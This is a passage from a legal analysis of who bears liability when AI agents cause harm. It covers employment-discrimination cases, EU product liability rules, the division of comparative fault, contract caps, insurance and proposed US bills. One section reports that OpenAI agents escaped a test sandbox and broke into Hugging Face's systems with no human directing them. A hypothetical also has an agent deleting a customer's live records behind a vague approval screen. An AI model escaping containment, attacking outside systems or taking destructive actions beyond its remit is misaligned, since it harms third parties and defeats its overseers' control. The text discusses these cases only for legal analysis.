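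In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a Supreme Court employment case, a manager dismissed Staub after relying on accusations from lower-ranking supervisors who were hostile to his military service. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, cites the decision for the point that the final decision-maker's use of judgment does not by itself break the link to an earlier wrong. The case concerned a federal employment statute and biased people, so it applies to defective software only by analogy, but the analogy is close where the approver relied on the AI agent's output.

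The developer has a stronger defense when the approval was informed. Suppose the screen had named the customer, listed its live records and said that deletion was permanent, and the employee had approved the deletion to get revenge on the distributor. The developer would have a strong argument that this deliberate act was the sole legal cause. It would also have a reasonable argument if the distributor had known for months that the AI agent was deleting the wrong folders, but had ignored an available fix and kept approving the agent's requests.

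Developers may also argue misuse, but a manufacturer has to allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as someone standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb. Approving requests too quickly is just as easy to foresee, and it may be the ordinary way people use the product. This defence would be stronger if the deployer had rewritten the software to remove a deletion check that users could not normally switch off.

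The sophisticated-user defence applies mainly to warnings. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said a manufacturer should have warned him that heating a refrigerant could produce a poisonous gas. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn trained technicians about a danger that people in their trade should already know.

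A developer of coding software could similarly argue that engineers know what a delete command does. This argument is persuasive if the engineer saw the command and knew what it would delete. It is much less persuasive if the screen identified a live database only by a string of letters and numbers, because an engineer's training teaches that deletion is dangerous in general, not that this command would erase the company's live data.

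In Action B, none of these defences looks strong enough to free the software company of all liability. Its screen hid the fact the employee most needed, and an employee with 180 requests to answer was likely to miss the problem. The employee's carelessness may still reduce the software company's share of the loss. In California, the company also could not rely on the AI agent's autonomy as a defence. The customer would find it harder to persuade the court that its records were property than to overcome these defences.

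### When a developer is itself a legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday* illustrates another way to bring a claim against a developer. Workday supplies software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was never hired. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

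The federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated one of their traditional functions to it. Deciding which applicants get an interview is such a function. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in those decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

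The judge contrasted Workday with ordinary software suppliers. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then removed everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company would not be the employer's legal agent. An email provider that only delivered the rejections would not be an agent either.

The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company. Its software has no legal duties under the ruling and is not a defendant. The ruling is easy to misread on this point because it compares delegation to "an automated agent" with delegation to a live human, but the judge made that comparison to explain why a company cannot avoid the discrimination laws by using software to do the delegated work.

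At the hearing, the judge asked about a supplier that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that if the supplier could not be liable as a legal agent, apparently nobody would be. The judge dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination for lack of supporting facts, but allowed his claims that the software disproportionately affected applicants because of race, age or disability. Those claims do not require intent.

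On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed for a large group. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join. Workday argued that its system could not reject anyone unless the employer took some part. The judge answered that taking part in a decision is "broader than auto-rejections". An employer's click on "reject" would therefore not automatically free Workday from liability.

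Chang would give a recommendation that recruiters almost never overrule the same weight as an automatic rejection. This is sensible, because a recruiter who always follows the software isn't really making the decision. A court would still need evidence of how often recruiters disagreed with the software and whether they had good reasons to agree.

It is less certain that Workday is a legal agent in the Restatement's sense, because a principal must have a right to control its legal agent. Employers cannot see how Workday's software scores people. Chang replies that they can switch features off, audit and overrule results, and end the contract, and that a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. But most business customers have similar powers over their suppliers, so if these powers were enough, too many suppliers would be legal agents. The 2024 ruling relied mainly on the function that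 employers had delegated, and described Workday as not under their tight control.

California has since added a similar idea to its employment regulations. The October 2025 definition of an agent, which Chang quotes, covers a person who exercises a function traditionally belonging to the employer, including through an automated decision system. Here too, the agent is a person or company using the system.

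The case remains undecided. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disproportionate-effect claims. The judge allowed the claims and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge did not think an early appeal would bring the lawsuit closer to an end.

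In June the judge also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Law360 reports that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because the judge found that attorney-client privilege covers it. This could make it harder for the applicants to prove what Workday knew.

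More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was a legal agent. Workday also says that 112 of the employers in the applicants' declarations had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

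Even a final win for the applicants would give the customer in Action B little direct help. The ruling depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes. Outside those statutes, the customer would still need to show a defect or carelessness to prove a tort, even if the software company were a legal agent.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European law will soon make some of these claims much easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly defines software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. DataGuidance's *EU* cites a recital, or explanatory passage, saying that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer.

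Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A correction in May 2026 fixed a one-day gap in the dates, so the new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. This could cause disputes over AI agents that go on sale before the change and receive major updates afterwards.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning. A hurried approval is a foreseeable use of an AI agent, so a European claimant could make most of the same arguments about hidden effects and missing safeguards. A developer that still controls its software can also be liable for a defective update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

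The directive deals with the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside complex software. Once claimants show that their case is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A court can go further if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage. If the claimant shows that either is likely, the court presumes it. The developer can rebut any of the presumptions, for example with logs showing that the software did exactly what the user clearly asked.

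Suppose someone stores family photographs with an online company, and an employee there carelessly approves an AI agent's request to delete them. Under Article 13, if the agent was defective, the employee's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the owner of the photographs. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the storage company afterwards, but the owner does not have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

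A court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault helped cause the damage. An owner who personally approved the deletion would therefore have to argue that the approval was reasonable, perhaps because the screen showed only "remove duplicates". Article 15 prevents the developer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

These rules would not help the customer in Action B if it is a company, because the directive gives only natural persons (human beings) a right to compensation. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Even a self-employed person therefore could not use the directive to recover for lost business records.

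Purely financial losses fall outside it too. The baker whose AI agent bought a $1,800 plane ticket has lost money, but not property or data. Both the baker and the customer in Action B would have to rely on other national law, such as contract or negligence.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped with some of those other claims. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would have applied to claims based on fault, so businesses could have benefited as well.

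### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some of the same design choices before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, disregard that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

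These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. An AI agent that orders pumps or clears storage would not normally count as high-risk.

Where the duties apply, a breach could help an injured person claim compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If a high-risk medical device lacked a practical way for its operator to stop it, an injured patient could use that failure to support a claim against the manufacturer, even if the operator had approved the treatment.

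## Dividing the loss among those liable

In Action B, the employee, the distributor and the software company may all be liable for the customer's $900,000 loss. The employee approved a vague request, the distributor set up a poor review, and the software company supplied a screen that hid what its AI agent was about to delete. If the customer can prove all this and the court treats the customer's records as property, the court must then decide how much responsibility each party bears and from whom the customer can collect.

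### How percentages become payments

Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility for a loss. Jurors set the percentages without a formula, by considering how careless each party was and how directly its conduct caused the harm.

Courts can also divide a loss between a careless party and one that supplied a defective product. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart injured a customer, and the jury assigned 80% of the fault to the supermarket and 20% to the cart's manufacturer. The California Supreme Court held that those percentages should determine what each company paid, although the manufacturer's liability did not depend on carelessness.

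Suppose the jury in Action B assigns 20% to the employee, 45% to the distributor and 35% to the software company. Their shares are $180,000, $405,000 and $315,000. Another jury could easily choose different percentages.

The customer may be partly at fault too. If it kept no backup and the jury put 20% of the fault on it, many states would subtract that share and let it recover up to $720,000. But most states bar claimants whose share of the fault is too large. In some, the bar applies at 50%, so a customer with 49% of the fault could recover $459,000 and one with 50% would get nothing. A few states, including Maryland, still use contributory negligence, which generally bars a claimant who was at fault at all.

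The next step is to decide who pays if one defendant cannot. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the customer loses $315,000 if the software company is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the customer may collect the full $900,000 from any one defendant, but no more than that in total. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim contribution, which is repayment of the excess by the others. If they cannot pay, that defendant bears the loss instead of the customer.

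Many states mix the two rules. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as the cost of rebuilding records, but only severally liable for losses such as pain and distress. Other states impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold.

When one liable party settles, the amount the others owe falls, but states differ on how much. If the software company settles with the customer for $100,000, some states subtract that amount, so the distributor owes $800,000. Others subtract the software company's whole share of the fault, so the distributor owes $585,000 and the customer bears the loss from settling for too little.

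### The employer carries the employee's share

The distributor is vicariously liable for the employee's carelessness, so it owes the employee's $180,000 as well as its own $405,000, or $585,000 in total. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Restatement rule that an employer in this position is "liable for the entire share of comparative responsibility assigned to the other". The rule applies even where liability is otherwise several.

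Adding an employee's share of the liability to the employer's can also push the employer over a threshold. In Pennsylvania, a defendant with at least 60% of the liability can have to pay the whole judgment. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (Panella, 2021), a union had given an employee a company car. The employee's husband drove it while drunk and hit a pedestrian, Keith Spencer, who suffered permanent brain injuries. Bordas Law's *Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act* gives the jury's percentages as 45% for the union, 19% for the employee and 36% for the husband. The trial court refused to combine the union's share with its employee's, but the appeals court held that Spencer was entitled to have them combined, which brought the union's share to 64%.

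The numbers in Action B are almost the same. The distributor's own 45% would fall short of the Pennsylvania threshold, but adding the employee's 20% brings it to 65%. The customer could then collect all $900,000 from the distributor, while the software company, at 35%, would owe only $315,000.

The judges in *Spencer* also suggested that Pennsylvania's threshold applies only when the claimant may have been at fault. If that is right, a blameless customer could collect the full damages from the software company too. But Koch, Beitz and Becker (2021) point out in *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Suggests a New Limitation* that the remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts.

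An employer that pays for an employee's carelessness may have a right to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English lorry driver ran over his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then successfully sued the son in the company's name. The case was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring similar claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. California law, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

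### Benavides v. Tesla

American juries have rarely had to divide fault between a person supervising an automated system and the company that built it. The best-known example is *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using the driver-assistance system Autopilot. Electrek reports that McGee was reaching down for his dropped phone when the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

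McGee was clearly careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group supporting Tesla on appeal, notes that he admitted looking down, reaching for the phone, speeding and ignoring traffic signals. It adds that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers that they still had to pay attention while using Autopilot.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33% share of those losses, about $43 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

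The jury also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Tesla therefore owed $243 million, nearly twice the victims' whole loss, although it bore a third of the fault.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a manufacturer followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. It also argues that the Constitution caps punitive damages in this case at the amount of the compensation, which would cut them from $200 million to about $43 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which asked the court in July to overturn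 the entire verdict, lists the case as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

If the verdict stands, it will give claimants a useful example of a jury holding the developer liable even though the human supervisor was mostly at fault and had ignored its warnings. But one jury's division of fault does not bind another, and approving an AI agent's action differs from supervising a car.

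A driver has to watch the road continuously, notice danger without a prompt and react within seconds, while an approver receives a specific question and can usually take time to answer it. A careless approval is therefore harder to excuse than a driver's lapse, and a jury might assign well over 67% of the fault to someone who read "permanently delete all records for this customer" and clicked yes.

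On the other hand, a driver who looks up can see the stop sign, while the employee in Action B could see only the three words on the software company's screen. The company therefore had much more control over what the employee knew than Tesla had over what McGee knew, which supports giving the employee a smaller share of the loss than McGee's. An employee who gives an AI agent standing permission and then watches it work for hours is much more like a driver.

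### How jurors judge people who follow or override AI

Experiments on medical cases offer some evidence of how jurors treat a person who accepts a machine's advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

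In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). A higher score means the doctor seemed more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
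| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In both experiments, doctors who rejected standard advice fared worst. The gap between accepting and rejecting that advice fell from 1.90 points in the first experiment to 0.71 in the second, so the first result may overstate how strongly jurors favour people who follow AI. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was careless. These doctors also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it, at 6.03 versus 5.31.

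Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases against radiologists who had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist failed to spot bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

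When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same team, in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who had overridden a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% found the radiologist careless for doing so after looking at the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the warning. The mistake was the same in both cases, so the second look made the radiologist seem more careful even though it did not help the patient.

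These results would modestly help the employee in Action B, who accepted the software's proposal. However, the doctors had scans and patient files to examine, and the experiments tested only whether the doctor was liable, not how to divide the loss among several defendants. "Remove unused storage" may also seem less like a standard recommendation once jurors know that it erased a customer's records.

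The experiments also suggest that approvers have a reason to say yes. Suppose an engineer refuses an AI agent's request to install a security update, and hackers then exploit the flaw it would have fixed. The refusal would look bad in court. A deployer that wants its staff to refuse doubtful requests should record their reasons for refusing, so that a sensible refusal does not look careless later.

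### Where the blame for the AI goes

Jurors may also blame the AI agent itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US participants to each judge two of four invented accidents, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the company that built and ran the AI system, and the system itself. About 36% put some fault on the system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

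Three participants initially divided the loss in one case the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first then moved the AI's entire share to the company. The second split it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and reduced the company's to 30%. On a $900,000 loss, that change would cost the victim an additional $135,000.

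Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the answers the researchers analysed. In 71 of these, at least some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was a proportional increase like the second participant's. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift away from the company in 26 of 95 answers.

One of the four cases resembled Action B. A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbouring shop's records from a server the two businesses shared. The shopkeeper had ignored two emails recommending backups. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they gave the shopkeeper an average of 41.2% of the fault. The customer in Action B should therefore expect close questioning about its own backups.

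The participants were educated online volunteers who did not hear lawyers' arguments or discuss the case with other jurors. The AI system in the deletion case also never asked for approval, so the experiment does not show how much fault jurors would assign to a person who approved the action. But it suggests a gap in California's rule against blaming the AI. The rule stops a defendant from arguing that the software acted alone, but jurors could still shift the software's share of the fault to the victim.

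### How contracts move the loss

The distributor and the software company can agree in advance how to divide losses between themselves. A liability cap limits what one owes the other, and an indemnity requires one to cover the other's losses or liabilities.

Developers' standard terms usually favour the developer. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments, and they made users responsible for actions the service took on their instructions. Both companies' standard business terms capped liability at 12 months' fees, with some exceptions.

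Suppose the distributor pays the software company $5,000 a month and their contract has a similar cap, which comes to $60,000. If the customer collects all $900,000 from the distributor, the distributor would normally be entitled to $315,000 in contribution. If the cap covers that claim, the distributor gets only $60,000 and bears $840,000, including $255,000 of the software company's share.

The distributor could argue that the cap's wording covers only claims for breach of contract. It could also try to show serious misconduct. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm company failed to pass on an alarm from a New York skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the company's contract could not limit its liability if it had been grossly negligent, meaning much more careless than in an ordinary mistake.

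An indemnity can shift even more money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to protect business customers against some intellectual-property claims, such as a claim that the model's output infringes copyright. That would not help the distributor, because its customer is complaining about deleted records. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use also required businesses to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims arising from the businesses' use of the service.

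If the software company had a similar clause and a court enforced it fully, the distributor would bear the entire $900,000, whichever company the customer sued. The distributor could reasonably object, since courts often require very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's carelessness.

### Why a cap does not bind the customer

The $60,000 cap does not limit what the customer can recover from the software company. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and the customer never accepted the software company's terms. The customer's claim comes from tort law, so the distributor could not waive it.

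The answer may change if the customer agreed to a liability limit elsewhere. Its contract with the distributor might let the distributor's suppliers rely on the same cap as the distributor. The customer might also have accepted the software company's terms through its own account. A court would have to decide whether those terms covered a deletion that happened through someone else's account.

The cap's effect on the distributor therefore depends on which party the customer collects from. The table keeps the same percentages but changes the other assumptions. It assumes the employee cannot pay and leaves out any indemnity.

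| Situation | Distributor bears | Software company bears | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer collects each company's share from that company | $585,000 | $315,000 | $0 |
| The customer collects everything from the distributor, and the cap limits contribution to $60,000 | $840,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The distributor is insolvent, with joint and several liability | $0 | $900,000 | $0 |
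| The distributor is insolvent, with several liability | $0 | $315,000 | $585,000 |

The distributor can negotiate the cap, though it can't choose which company the customer collects from. In this example, any cap of at least $315,000 would restore the jury's division. Business contracts sometimes set a higher limit for data loss than for other claims, and a deployer that gives an AI agent access to its customers' records has good reason to ask for one.

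### Insurance

Liability insurance pays claims that outsiders bring against the policyholder, up to a limit. Most businesses have a general liability policy, but it probably wouldn't cover Action B. The standard American form covers injuries and damage to tangible property and excludes most losses of electronic data. The distributor would need cyber insurance or a policy covering mistakes in its professional or technology services.

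Some insurers are also excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a wider exclusion for some management and professional policies, which applies to claims connected with almost any use of AI. Under wording that broad, a human's approval of the action would not restore cover, because the claim would still involve an AI agent.

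Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a faulty update to a popular AI agent could cause thousands of losses on the same day.

Others sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering AI liability insurance backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and another start-up, AIUC, launched with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. A deployer should check what the policy requires of its approval process. If cover depends on a person reviewing every deletion, switching on automatic approval could leave the deployer uninsured.

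Suppose the distributor has a policy that covers Action B up to $500,000. If the $60,000 cap leaves the distributor with $840,000 to pay, it still has to pay $340,000 itself, plus any deductible. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to recover from others, but with the same limits, so the cap would also apply to the distributor's insurer.

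## How proposed laws would change the result

In Action B, the customer can at least identify an employee who approved the action. The most recent bills in Congress address cases in which nobody approved anything.

### When no human approved the harm

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* notes that no human directed it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, Hugging Face was the outsider, and there was no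 approver.

If a person had done this, prosecutors could have used the CFAA. Some of its offences cover damage that an intruder causes recklessly or even by accident, but the intruder must have intended to enter the system. Software is not a person who can have that intent, and OpenAI's staff apparently had not wanted to attack anyone.

The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that present law might leave nobody liable (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University said that hacking laws could fall short because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote with humans in mind (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

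Weil's warning fits hacking law better than tort law. Ohm also told the senators that civil courts could hold AI companies to account under state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless in containing the test. That claim might still fail if Hugging Face's only loss was the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, because tort law limits claims for purely financial loss.

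If an engineer had read and approved a request to enter Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors would have had a person who intended the access, which would have changed the position under the CFAA. A company that lets its AI agents run unattended may therefore be safer under hacking law than one that asks its staff to approve risky steps, which is a bad incentive.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

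Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to close this gap by amending the CFAA. Their bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, in both criminal and civil cases. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its AI agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

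Under that standard, OpenAI could be liable for the Hugging Face intrusion even if no one intended it. The parties would dispute whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, but "should have known" is a negligence standard, and criminal law seldom punishes negligence alone. A court would probably accept this standard more readily in a civil claim than in a prosecution.

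The standard for operators is less clear. In 葉's summary, operators would be liable if they knew that their AI agent would recklessly cause damage. Roll Call describes liability for reckless deployment, which is easier to prove. Suppose an employee approves "fix the connection to the supplier's system", and the AI agent breaks into that system to do it. The employee did not know this would happen. The approval might still be reckless, but only if the employee realised there was a serious risk and ignored it. Approving a harmless-looking request while tired would not meet either standard. It is also uncertain whether "operator" would include the employee or only the employer.

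The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as already introduced. Some of Hawley's fellow Republicans were wary at the hearing the day before the announcement. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China.

### The CLAIM Act

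A discussion draft from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further for civil claims. She released the draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the journalist Nicholas Wu (2026) writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

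The customer in Action B is a third party of this kind. If the draft covers its loss, the customer might only have to prove that the software company's AI agent caused the loss. It would not have to prove that the company was careless.

Published descriptions of the draft don't specify how a human's approval would affect liability. Under ordinary strict liability, a defendant can still argue that a later event was the sole legal cause, but a careless approval by another company's employee would rarely be enough. If that argument failed, the software company would pay the customer and might claim contribution from the distributor. If a bill instead excluded every user-approved action from liability, developers could protect themselves by adding approval screens and would have little reason to make them informative.

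### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, ending the state-by-state argument over whether software counts as a product.

Under section 101, a claimant could sue a developer for a careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Approving requests too quickly is a foreseeable use, or at worst a foreseeable misuse. "Design" includes unexpected behaviours, so the software company could not avoid a claim by proving that it never intended its AI agent to treat live records as unused.

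The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". This would remove the customer's biggest difficulty in Action B, because the customer could recover the $900,000 even if its records did not count as property.

Deployers would face much less liability. Under section 102, they would be liable only if they substantially modified the AI system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Using the system as the developer intended is neither. An employee who approves a vague request on the developer's own screen is using the system as intended, and the same is probably true of a user who turns on an automatic approval setting that the developer supplied.

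If the software company is in the lawsuit and can pay, the court must dismiss the distributor at the distributor's request. The software company might then owe all $900,000, instead of the $315,000 in the earlier example. The bill does not settle whether the software company could recover some of that from the distributor under state law.

The customer might also bring a separate state-law negligence claim against the distributor. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The distributor would argue that the claim conflicts with the bill because it would bring back a defendant whom Congress wanted courts to dismiss. The customer could answer that the bill expressly allows states to give stronger protection.

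The distributor would lose its protection if the software company were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Section 302 would let a court hold the distributor, as deployer, liable to the same extent as the developer. The distributor could then claim indemnity from the developer, but would recover little if the developer had no money. A deployer would therefore have good reason to check a small supplier's insurance before buying its AI agent.

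Section 201 would make contract terms unenforceable if they "unreasonably" limited liability for harm the product caused. The $60,000 cap in the earlier example might then be unenforceable, though the companies would still argue over what "unreasonably" means.

Because of a drafting problem, a company that lost its records might have no right to sue under the bill, even though the sponsors evidently meant to protect businesses. The bill defines "claimant" to include companies, and the heading of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But section 301, which creates the right to sue, lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant a human being, and a court might read the bill the same way.

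Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Much of the bill would only hold AI to the product liability rules that carmakers and toy companies already follow. The objection is stronger against two parts that go further. The bill would create liability for purely financial loss, and it would apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before Congress passed it, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Developers cannot go back and redesign or insure products they have already sold.

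### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their products in professional work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and maintain documents describing how its model works and where it fails.

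The version introduced in the U.S. Senate would also block state-law claims against developers that qualify. It makes exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside the professional use of the product.

Suppose an AI agent proposes ten times the right dose of a drug and a hospital doctor approves it. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient could not sue the developer for carelessly designing the approval screen and would have to sue the doctor or the hospital. Human approval would matter more under this bill than under the other four, because the bill protects the developer on the grounds that a professional is involved.

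The case for this rule is that professionals are trained to judge the software's output and owe duties to their clients. Better documentation would help them choose suitable tools, but a doctor can't tell from a general description of a model's weaknesses that a particular dose is wrong. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists got far fewer cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Lummis's bill would make professionals liable for such mistakes even if they lacked the time or information to catch them.

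### The AI AGENT Act

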